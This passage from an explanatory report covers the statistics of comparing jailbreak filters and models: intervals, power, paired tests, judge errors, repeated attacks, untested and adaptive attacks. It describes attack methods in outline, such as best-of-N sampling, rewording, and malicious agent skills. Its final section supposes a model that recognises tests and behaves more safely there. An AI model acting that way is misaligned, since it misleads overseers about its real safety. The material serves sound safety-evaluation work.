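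The protection also depends on the prior and the rest of the model. Early stopping tends to happen during a filter's lucky run, so the filter's observed lead is too large on average. A realistic prior shrinks the lead by the right amount, but a uniform prior may shrink it too little. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

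The order of the prompts also matters. If a test set begins with crude jailbreaks and ends with sophisticated ones, stopping early will make both filters look safer than they are, and may favour the one that is better at blocking crude attacks. Pilditch therefore recommends shuffling the prompts. The institute's evaluation software does this only if the tester turns the option on.

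## How much small jailbreak evaluations can show

Most published jailbreak tests are too small to show a significant difference between two fairly good safety measures, but they can still make choosing the better one much more likely. Beyer and colleagues report that the common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. They calculate that key results from a 2024 paper by a leading AI lab would have been inconclusive if the lab had relied only on public datasets.

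Recent tests are often no larger. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to design harnesses, layers of rules and code that control what an AI agent may do. For each model and type of work, it tests 35 attacks that come directly from a malicious user and 35 hidden in material the agent reads, so each successful attack counts for 2.9 percentage points. The main results have no error bars. On finance tasks with a model called GLM-5, the new harness let through three direct attacks (8.6%) and an older defence, Progent, let through one (2.9%). The agent completed 83% of ordinary tasks with the new harness and 47% with Progent, a difference that would probably matter more to many companies than the two extra attacks.

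### Error bars on small samples

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these intervals are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

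They checked this by simulation, drawing 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100% and generating 200 datasets of each size for each rate. With 100 items per dataset, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The problem is worse for rates near zero, which a good filter should have. If a filter's true attack success rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 attempts will succeed. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. As a result, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

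Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no successes. Both are easy to calculate. For filter A, with 6 successes in 50, they give nearly the same interval.

| Method | 95% interval for filter A |
|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 3% to 21% |
| Wilson | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| Bayesian with a uniform prior | 5.7% to 23.9% |

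The higher upper limit could change a decision about whether A is safe enough to deploy, but the comparison with B barely changes. The interval for A's advantage is −5 to 25 points with the central limit theorem and −5 to 24 points with uniform priors.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) studies samples of fewer than 100 items and presents evalstats, a free program that automatically chooses a suitable method. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate and warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average varies. In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow. When two systems received the same items and each result was a yes or no, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items.

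### Low power and a good chance of choosing correctly

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the statistical power of eight collections of test prompts, including AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If one model gives a harmful reply to 1% of such requests and another to 0.5%, a test at the 5% significance level detects the difference in only 22.6% of Kaur's simulations. The bell-curve approximation gives about 24%.

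For 80% power with a one-sided test, the number of prompts needed per model is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995)/0.005² ≈ 3,679.

This is about seven times the size of AdvBench. The largest of the eight collections has 2,100 prompts and a power of 59.3%.

A company that only has to choose a model is in a much better position. With 520 prompts per model, it should expect about 5.2 harmful replies from the worse model and 2.6 from the better one. The better model has the lower count 77.6% of the time, ties 9.6% of the time, and has the higher count 12.8% of the time. If the company picks the model with the lower count and tosses a coin for ties, it picks the better model about 82% of the time.

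Over 10,000 similar requests, the worse model would give 50 more harmful replies than the better one. Picking the model with the lower count in the evaluation has a regret of about 9, meaning 9 more harmful replies on average than if the company always picked the better model. If the worse model is already in use and the company follows the significance rule, it keeps that model 77% of the time, so the regret is about 39.

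With 3,679 prompts per model, the model with the lower count would be the better one more than 99% of the time. The same is true of any comparison where a one-sided 5% test has 80% power and the bell curve is a good approximation. So a company that waits for a test of that size is delaying its choice until it has almost no doubt.

The 82% figure assumes that one model is twice as safe as the other. If the true rates were 1% and 0.9%, the lower count would pick out the safer model only slightly more often than a coin toss, but choosing the wrong one would add only 10 harmful replies per 10,000 requests.

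### Intervals that overlap

Some advice on evaluating language models is even stricter than the significance rule. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend declaring a difference between two models only when their intervals do not overlap. They want to stop people from reading too much into small leaderboard gaps, and the rule is reasonable for that purpose.

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant at the 5% level. The usual intervals separate only when the gap between the two success rates exceeds 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. The difference is significant once the gap exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, which is smaller. If 6 jailbreaks succeed against A, the difference becomes significant in a z-test when 14 succeed against B. The intervals don't separate until 18 succeed against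 B, when the p-value is about 0.005.

A company that has to run one of the two filters can't use "no winner" as an answer. It can instead use Hariri and colleagues' formula for the probability that the ranking of two models is correct. For the filters, the formula gives 0.90, the same as the earlier calculation with uniform priors, even though the intervals overlap.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations shows how much the two tasks can differ. In it, a student must choose among eight prompts that tell a small language model how to sort support tickets into categories. Arawjo ran all eight on 120 tickets, treated those results as the truth, and repeatedly drew samples of 20 tickets to see what the student would conclude.

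- If the student took the prompt with the highest score, it was not the best one 43% of the time.
- If the student drew error bars of one standard error and looked for bars that didn't overlap, they separated only 0.1% of the time.
- After correcting for the 28 possible comparisons, evalstats ruled out the worst prompt in 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, it did so in 97%.

The student has to use some prompt, and taking the highest score finds the best one 57% of the time, while a random choice among eight would find a single best prompt 12.5% of the time. Arawjo presents the 43% as a warning against judging by eye but doesn't report how much worse the other choices were, and a student who picked a close second would have lost little. The corrected intervals are still useful for deciding whether to label another 60 tickets.

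Li and colleagues choose much as the student does. Their search returns the harness with the highest score among those that complete the full evaluation. They use a statistical bound only to stop testing candidates that are clearly worse than having no defence. They then measure the chosen harness on new tasks, so the winner's curse doesn't inflate the published result.

### Testing both filters on the same prompts

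Testers can often learn more from the same number of attempts by running the same prompts against both filters. If they use different prompts, one filter may do worse only because it got harder ones.

The forum post *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* describes a more general version of this problem. Two people each estimate how much a different project would reduce carbon emissions, then multiply by their own very uncertain estimate of how much good a reduction does. Errors in that second estimate can decide the comparison, even though the true value is the same for both projects and should cancel out. Testing two filters on the same prompts cancels out the difficulty of the prompts in a similar way.

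Suppose the company had used one set of 50 prompts, with these results:

| | Blocked by B | Got past B |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked by A** | 38 | 6 |
| **Got past A** | 1 | 5 |

The totals are still 6 successes against A and 11 against B. The 38 prompts that both filters blocked and the 5 that neither blocked don't help show which filter is better. Of the other seven, A alone blocked six and B alone blocked one. If the filters were equally good, each of these seven prompts would be equally likely to be blocked by A alone or by B alone. The probability of a split at least as uneven as six to one would then be 2 × (1 + 7)/2⁷ = 0.125, which is the exact p-value.

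The standard error of the difference falls from 7.4 points to about 5.1, roughly what the testers would get from 105 separate attempts per filter. With uniform priors, the probability that A is better rises from 0.90 to about 0.96. With the sceptical prior, A's expected advantage rises from 3.1 points to 4.9, which makes it easier to justify a switch that has drawbacks.

The p-value depends on the test. Arawjo recommends the McNemar mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the exact result observed and gives 0.07. A simple test that relies on the central limit theorem gives almost exactly 0.05. The company could therefore call the result significant or not, but A is ahead by ten points whichever test it uses. For the interval, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method, which gives −1 to 21 points. In Arawjo's simulations, this method had better worst-case coverage than a Bayesian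 method that Bowyer and colleagues had proposed for paired results.

Pairing helps only if the filters tend to fail on the same prompts. If the 6 successes against A and the 11 against B had all been on different prompts, the standard error would be about 8.1 points, slightly larger than with separate samples, and the exact p-value would be 0.33. So little overlap is unlikely with ordinary filters, because some jailbreaks are better than others.

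Some automated attacks adapt their wording to the system they are attacking, so the two filters never receive the same final prompt. Testers can still attack both filters starting from the same set of harmful requests, use the same budget for each, and pair the results by request.

### Prompts that are variations of each other

Many test sets contain families of similar prompts, such as one role-play story with different harmful requests inserted. A filter that detects the story may block the whole family, so fifty similar prompts provide less information than fifty unrelated ones.

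Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0, the prompts behave as if they were unrelated. If ρ is 1, a filter blocks either all of a family or none of it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a test set is worth only about 29% of its apparent size.

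Suppose the company's testers had built each set of 50 attempts from 10 stories with 5 variations each, and the correlation was 0.3. The design effect is then 2.2, so each filter has effectively faced about 23 attempts. The standard error of the difference rises from 7.4 points to about 11, and the p-value rises from 0.18 to about 0.37. A is still the better choice if switching has no drawbacks. But with the sceptical prior, A's expected advantage falls from 3.1 points to 1.7. If the company considers switching as bad as a two-point increase in attacks, it should keep B.

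Adding ten new stories to such a test would help much more than adding a hundred variations of the first ten. With a correlation of 0.3, the variations of one story can never provide more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, unrelated attempts, however many the testers write.

Kaur notes that the design effect is an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly. Bowyer and colleagues tested a standard correction for families of related items and found that its intervals still had the wrong coverage on small samples. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each family has its own success rate.

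Repeated replies to one prompt also form a family. Kaur discusses Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an early language model. Anthropic generated five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts led to a harmful reply. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per reply matters more to users, but Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful replies. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful replies, the rate per reply was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

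Changing the unit of analysis can also change whether a result is statistically significant. In *RuntimeTickets*, Gao, Liu and He (2026) tested a defence for agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts, often written by strangers. A malicious skill may, for example, email the user's passwords to an attacker. The defence checks each message the agent tries to send against what the current task requires. Gao and colleagues compared it with a simpler defence that allows any message to an approved address.

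| | New defence | Approved addresses only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs that got through | 0% | 15.8% | 0.03 |
| Skills with at least one attack that got through | 0% | 45.5% | 0.06 |

The first row treats each run as a separate piece of evidence. The second counts each malicious skill and its harmless twin together as one, however many runs used the skill, because runs of the same skill are likely to end the same way. The second analysis also uses a slightly different definition of a successful attack and includes runs that ended abnormally.

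The percentages and the p-value in the second row fit a result of 5 skills out of 11. If two defences differ on only five skills, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the difference could not have been significant at the 5% level. But all five skills favoured the new defence, which blocked no harmless runs, while the simpler defence blocked 5.7% of them. Someone choosing between them on these results should take the new one whether the p-value is 0.03 or 0.06, unless it costs much more to run.

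### When neither filter lets anything through

If none of 50 attempts succeeds against either filter, the sample shows no difference between them for either rule to use. Attack success rates of up to about 5.8% remain plausible for each filter, because a filter that lets through 5.8% of attacks still has a 5% chance of blocking all 50. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

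With the same prior for both filters, the expected difference is zero, so the company should choose on other grounds. It should keep B if A refuses more harmless requests or costs more to run. If the company has a reason to expect one filter to be stronger, such as an earlier test, it should choose that filter.

A perfect score on a larger test is stronger evidence that a filter works. With uniform priors, the expected jailbreak success rate is 1.9% for a filter that blocked all 50 attempts and 0.2% for one that blocked all 520.

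The prior has an unusually large effect when both filters show zero successes in 50 attempts. With uniform priors, perfect information about their true rates would then be worth about 0.95 percentage points, nearly three times as much as after the original result of six and eleven successes. With a prior equivalent to one success in 100 earlier attempts, it would be worth about 0.33 points.

Harder attacks are often more useful than more attacks of the same kind. If both filters block every crude jailbreak, a few days with a skilled red-teamer may reveal a difference between them sooner than another 500 crude jailbreaks would.

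### Deciding whether one model is safe enough

Kaur focuses mainly on certifying a single model, which can take much less data than comparing two. If a model's true harm rate is 1%, it has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful replies to 299 prompts. A clean result on 299 prompts therefore makes a rate of 1% or more hard to believe. Detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model.

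Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes.

1. The evaluator compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable harm rate and an acceptable one. In Kaur's main examples, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.
2. *O* is the odds before the test that the model is unacceptable, and *L* is how many times worse it would be to deploy an unacceptable model than to delay an acceptable one.
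3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying *O* by this ratio gives the odds after the test.
4. Deployment has the lower expected loss if the new odds are no more than 1/*L*. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be at most 1/(*L* × *O*).

This expected-utility calculation does not use the 5% significance level. The table gives the number of prompts a model must respond to without a harmful reply. The last two rows assume the two hypotheses are equally likely before the test.

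| Standard | Unacceptable rate 1% | Unacceptable rate 0.1% | Unacceptable rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of a clean result at the unacceptable rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Wrong deployment is 10 times as bad as delay | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Wrong deployment is 100 times as bad as delay | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts would be enough for the 1% rate if a wrong deployment is up to about 13 times as bad as a delay. It would be far from enough for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, which might still be a high rate for help with a weapon.

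The same calculation works when some attacks succeed. Suppose the company considers an attack success rate of 10% acceptable and 20% unacceptable. Filter A's 6 successes in 50 are 2⁶ × (0.8/0.9)⁴⁴, or about 0.36, times as likely at the 20% rate as at the 10% rate. If the company starts from even odds between the two rates, it should deploy the chatbot with A only if a wrong deployment is less than about 2.8 times as bad as a delay.

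The result depends heavily on the two rates the evaluator compares. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% counts as acceptable in Kaur's 1% example, but a regulator might disagree. The prompts also have to be independent and resemble those the model will receive in use.

Kaur's framework also covers red-teamers who change their approach as they learn. Their attempts aren't independent, so a campaign of a hundred attempts by one expert counts as a single trial. That trial can still be very informative. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unacceptable models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine. If unacceptable models had a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no harmful responses to lower the odds as much.

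If the campaign would also succeed against 90% of acceptable models, its result would not help testers tell which kind of model they had attacked. Testers therefore need to know how often their attacks succeed against a model known to be weak and one known to be strong. Kaur writes that laboratories often build weak reference models but almost never publish the success rate against them.

### Mistakes by automated judges

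All these calculations assume that the testers counted the successes correctly. In large tests, another language model usually judges whether each attack succeeded. Random mistakes add noise, but a judge that makes more mistakes with one filter than with the other can make the filters appear to differ when they don't.

Suppose six attacks actually succeeded against each filter. When A blocks an attack, it always returns a standard refusal, while B sometimes cuts the reply off after a few alarming but useless sentences. The judge scores A's replies correctly but counts five of B's cut-off replies as successes. The testers therefore see 6 successes against A and 11 against B, a difference due entirely to the judge's errors.

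Checking how often the judge agrees with people might not reveal the problem. In this example, the judge is right about 95 of the 100 replies. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 0.80, which researchers usually consider very good. In Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no scores, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still resulted in a false positive rate of about 37% in a test that should have had a rate of 5%.

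A larger sample makes this worse. If the judge made mistakes at the same rate with 500 attempts per filter, it would count 60 successes against A and 110 against B, for a p-value below 0.0001. The significance rule would then lead to the same unfounded switch as the empirical success rule, and the evidence for switching would look much stronger.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, a method other statisticians developed to correct automated labels with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form, people score a random sample of the replies, and the testers add the average difference (human score minus judge score) to the judge's overall result. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 attacks against B and counts 22% as successes. People check 100 of them at random and find 13 successes where the judge found 23. The corrected rate is 22% − 10%, or 12%.

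The correction can change which option looks better. Arawjo uses simulated data to compare two versions of a system that writes feedback, one with extra rules for plain writing. The judge tends to give long answers higher scores, and it scores the plain version 0.08 points lower (out of 25). After a correction based on 15 human-scored items per version, the plain version is 1.43 points ahead, close to its true lead of 1.5. A developer who looked only at the judge's agreement with the human scores, which was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, would have trusted the judge and rejected the better version.

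How much the automated scores add depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. If people check *n* of *N* replies, the result is about as precise as it would be with

*n*/(1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

human scores and no judge. With 100 human checks in 1,000 replies and a ρ² of 0.4, this is about 156. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and not using the judge at all if ρ² is below about 0.2. The people who check the replies should not know which filter produced them, and the testers must not use the same replies to improve the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human checks for each option. For the company's 100 replies, it would be simpler for someone to read them all.

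## What attack success rates leave out

Even if someone scores all 100 replies correctly, the attack success rates of 12% and 22% may not answer the company's question. They come from single attempts under test conditions, using the kinds of attack in the testers' pool. Real attackers can try again, use methods missing from the pool, and study whichever filter the company installs. A larger sample or a significance test would not correct for these differences.

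### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that testers should define in advance. The definition covers what counts as a harmful reply, which harmful requests matter and how common each one is, and what resources attackers have. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity).

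A medical study that compared three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition. The difference could be highly statistically significant without showing which treatment was better.

Published jailbreak comparisons sometimes give one attack more attempts than another. In 2023 Huang and others reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests against a version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared with 31% for the GCG attack. But they generated one reply per request for GCG and 392 for the new attack, then used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%.

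To show how much repetition alone can do, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller version of Llama 2 without any jailbreak. They generated 50 replies to each request, using a setting that makes replies more random, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply judged harmful. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for the same requests with a single reply each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries. These figures are only roughly comparable because the judges differed.

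The same 160 requests illustrate poor measurement. Ten of them were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Another request, in the adult content category, asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

Harmless requests in an attack sample make a filter that refuses too much look safer than it is. Suppose 5 of the 50 requests in each of the company's samples were harmless, and A refused all five in its sample while B answered all five in its own. Only 6 of the 11 successful attacks on B would then be real, the same number as for A, and A's apparent advantage would come entirely from over-refusal.

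Errors by the judge can also reverse a ranking. In one published test, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that a judge can be 80% accurate on each of two equally safe systems and still give them rates of 46% and 60%.

Chouldechova and colleagues would want a hypothesis test "at a minimum" before anyone claims one treatment is superior to another. That requirement applies to claims rather than choices, but their two conditions apply to both. An unfair comparison can lead the company to choose the wrong filter, whatever decision rule it uses.

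### Attackers who try more than once

A filter can have a lower attack success rate than another on the first attempt and a much higher one after several. For example, an erratic filter might let every prompt through with a probability of 5% per attempt, while a consistent filter always lets through the same 10% of prompts and blocks the rest. The table gives the share of prompts that succeed at least once.

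| Attempts per prompt | Erratic filter | Consistent filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% |

If testers ran 10,000 prompts once against each filter, the erratic one would lead by about 5 points, with a standard error of only 0.4 points. They could be almost certain that it does better on the first attempt and still choose the wrong filter for stopping persistent attackers.

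Which filter is better depends on how the harm arises. If attackers send 1,000 prompts 20 times each, the erratic filter lets through about 1,000 of the 20,000 attempts, spread over about 640 prompts. The consistent filter lets through 2,000 attempts, all from the same 100 prompts. The company should choose the erratic filter if every harmful reply does the same damage, but the consistent one if an attacker needs only one working answer, as with instructions for a weapon.

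This assumes that attackers keep sending the same prompt. If they reword a blocked request, and each new wording has an independent 10% chance of getting past the consistent filter, at least one of 20 wordings will succeed 88% of the time. The consistent filter is then worse after any number of attempts. Testers therefore need to vary the wording as well as repeat the prompt, and count how many harmful requests eventually succeed.

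Running hundreds of attempts per request is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to predict the result from fewer. They assume that each request has its own fixed probability of success per attempt, that attempts are independent, and that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If *R*(*n*) is the share of requests that have succeeded at least once after *n* attempts, then for large numbers of attempts

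*R*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *R*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α,

where α depends on how many requests have a very low probability of success. Testers estimate α from the number of successes on each request.

Two filters can look equally good after 10 attempts but differ widely after 100. Suppose 30% of requests have succeeded against each filter after 10 attempts. If α is 0.1 for one filter and 0.4 for the other, the formula predicts success rates of 44% and 72% after 100 attempts.

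Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method was wrong by 12.04 points. It treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability, so it assumes a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. With 10 attempts per request, their method predicted the rate after 50 attempts to within 2 points in both cases they report.

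They also found that, of two attack methods used against the model GPT-4.1-mini, the one that succeeded less often on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other. They did not compare filters. Every combination they tested ended with a success rate above 70%, so it's unclear how accurate the predictions would be for a filter that stops most requests indefinitely.

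### Choosing when some attacks are untested

The testers' pool may also omit some kinds of attack. Suppose it covers 90% of real attacks, and we know nothing about the other 10%. To set sampling error aside for now, suppose the true success rates on the covered attacks are 12% for A and 22% for B.

A's overall rate is 0.9 × 12% plus 0.1 times its rate on the untested attacks, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. This puts A's overall rate between 10.8% and 20.8%. B's is between 19.8% and 29.8%. These ranges overlap, so B could be the better filter.

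Economists call this partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would narrow the answer only to a range. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* shows that the width of the range equals the share of outcomes nobody can observe, here 10 percentage points for each filter. A company that reports 12% and 22% as the overall rates is assuming that the untested attacks succeed as often as the tested ones. Manski thinks such assumptions are rarely credible unless a well-run experiment has made the missing cases random.

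The company can still choose by comparing each filter's maximum regret, which is how much better the other filter could be. A leads by 10 points on 90% of attacks, which contributes 9 points to its overall advantage. The untested attacks can add or subtract up to 10 points, so the total is between −1 and 19. The maximum regret is therefore 1 point for choosing A and 19 points for choosing B, so the company should choose A, although it can't be sure which filter is better.

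| Share of attacks that are untested | Possible advantage of A | Maximum regret of choosing A | Maximum regret of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 to 14.5 points | 0 | 14.5 points |
| 10% | −1 to 19 points | 1 point | 19 points |
| 20% | −12 to 28 points | 12 points | 28 points |
| 50% | −45 to 55 points | 45 points | 55 points |

If less than about 9% of attacks are untested, A is better regardless of how the two measures perform on them. If the share is larger, A still has the smaller maximum regret, but its advantage is increasingly small compared with the company's uncertainty about the untested attacks.

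The share should be weighted by harm. If the untested 10% come from unusually skilled attackers and cause half of all the damage, the last row applies.

A company with a prior can use it here too. If 10% of attacks are untested, an engineer who expects A to let through 50 percentage points more of them than B should still choose A, because its expected overall advantage is 9 − 5 = 4 points. The theory is less settled when colleagues can't agree on a prior. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) studies this situation, including the case of a policy-maker who doubts that an experiment's results apply to the real population. It finds that choosing at random can be optimal even after seeing the data. But the company has no need to randomise if everyone's prior favours A, as happens when the differences they expect on untested attacks range up to 50 points either way.

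Manski also considers dividing people between two options to diversify. With 10% of attacks untested, under his formula 95% of traffic would go through A and 5% through B, lowering the maximum regret from 1 point to 0.95. With half of attacks untested, 55% would go through A, lowering the maximum from 45 points to about 25. But the formula assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which is false if attackers can search for the weaker filter.

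### Adding sampling error

In practice the company doesn't know the true rates on the tested attacks either. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, accounts for both problems, assuming the estimates follow a bell curve with a known standard error. As Stoye found in a simpler setting, the company should choose the measure the estimate favours if the untested attacks add little uncertainty relative to the standard error, and otherwise randomise between the two.

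With a standard error of 7.4 points and 10% of attacks untested, the company is just inside the region where it should randomise. But with A ahead by 10 points, the randomised rule would still choose A about 98% of the time. Its maximum regret is 5.00 points, compared with 5.04 for the empirical success rule, so randomising gains the company almost nothing.

The maximum of 5 points is higher than the 1 point in the table because it also covers filters that are equally good on the tested attacks. In that case, the test can't help the company choose between them, so the company has a 50% chance of losing up to 10 points on the untested attacks.

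Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that critics often call such worst cases implausible, and suggests considering only those that remain possible after seeing the data. The company could consider only the differences in its 95% interval, from 5 points in favour of B to 25 points in favour of A. With 10% of attacks untested, the maximum regret would be 14.5 points for choosing A and 32.5 for choosing B. A is still the better choice, but the ratio of the two regrets is about 1 to 2.2 instead of 1 to 19.

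When the untested part is large, the theory eliminates very few decision rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in a large class of these problems, every rule is admissible and infinitely many share the smallest maximum regret. A company in that position would gain more from learning about the untested attacks than from looking for a better rule.

Testing a few attacks of the missing kind may be enough to choose between A and B. If A blocks ten out of ten, the true success rate of such attacks against A is unlikely to be above about 26%. With success rates on the tested attacks of 12% for A and 22% for B, A's overall rate would then be at most 13.4%, well below the lowest possible rate for B.

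The 10% is the hardest number to check. The company can search its logs for kinds of attack the pool lacks, but it may not recognise the ones that worked. Manski acknowledges that decision theory covers only the possibilities the decision-maker has listed.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

These calculations also assume that attackers will use the same attacks whichever filter the company installs. In asking whether to extend a school-building programme in Burkina Faso to more villages, Yata similarly assumes that changing who is eligible would not change the programme's effect on any given village. This kind of assumption is harder to defend for filters, because attackers try to defeat whichever one the company installs.

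The company's totals of 6 and 11 could hide a weakness that attackers would exploit. Suppose the attempts against each filter included 40 of a common kind and 10 of a rare kind, with these results:

| Kind of attack | Successes against A | Successes against B |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Rare | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 6 of 50 (12%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |

If these are the true rates, A is better as long as the mix of attacks stays the same. But attackers who face A will learn that only the rare kind works, and once every attacker uses it, 60% of attacks will succeed. Against B, only 30% will succeed even if every attacker targets its weakest point. If the mix shifts equally under both filters, B becomes the better choice when the rare kind makes up more than 40% of attacks.

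Unlike the imaginary opponent in Stoye's game, these attackers are real. But the company should still estimate how many of them can adapt, since many will copy a published jailbreak and give up if it fails. With only ten attempts of the rare kind per filter, the difference between 60% and 30% could also be due to chance.

B's longer period of use may have biased the test against it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks developed directly on the target system from those developed elsewhere and transferred to it. If the pool came from the company's logs, many of the attacks may have been designed to beat B. B's 22% would then be the success rate of attackers who had studied B, while A's 12% would be the rate of attackers who hadn't studied A. A's rate could rise within weeks of the switch as attackers adapt to it.

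A fairer test would give red-teamers equal time with each filter and let them change their approach as they learn. This would measure how well each filter holds up against people who have studied it, although attackers with months to work may find weaknesses the red-teamers missed. If the company can easily go back to B, it can also install A and watch whether the attacks change.

### Models that behave differently in tests

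A language model might recognise a test and behave more safely in it than with real users. If both filters protect the same chatbot, this may not affect the choice between them. Suppose that, in tests, the chatbot refuses half of the attacks that would get past either filter and succeed in real use. The true rates are then 24% and 44%, and A is still better. But a company that judged A safe enough at 12% might not accept 24%.

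The problem is worse when the company compares two models, for example to choose between training methods. Suppose attacks succeed 6 times in 50 against the first model and 11 times in 50 against the second. In 15 of the attempts that the first model refused, its written reasoning included a remark that the request looked like a test. The second model's reasoning never did, and the company believes this model behaves normally.

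Those 15 refusals are similar to missing data, because they don't show what the first model would do with a real user. The first model's attack success rate is between 6 and 21 in 50, or 12% to 42%, depending on how many of those 15 attacks would have succeeded in real use. Ignoring sampling error, the first model could be up to 20 points worse than the second or up to 10 points better. To minimise its maximum regret, the company should choose the second model, even though that model did worse in the test. If it maximises expected utility, it should choose the first model only if it expects fewer than 5 of the 15 attacks to succeed in real use.

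A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case the range should be wider than 12% to 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a related problem with public test sets. If developers accidentally train a new version of a system on the test questions, comparing its score with the old version's is no longer fair.

Testers could rewrite the 15 attacks to resemble ordinary traffic and run them again. If the first model then refuses them without mentioning a test, the company has better reason to choose it. Running more attempts in the original format would only show more precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test.
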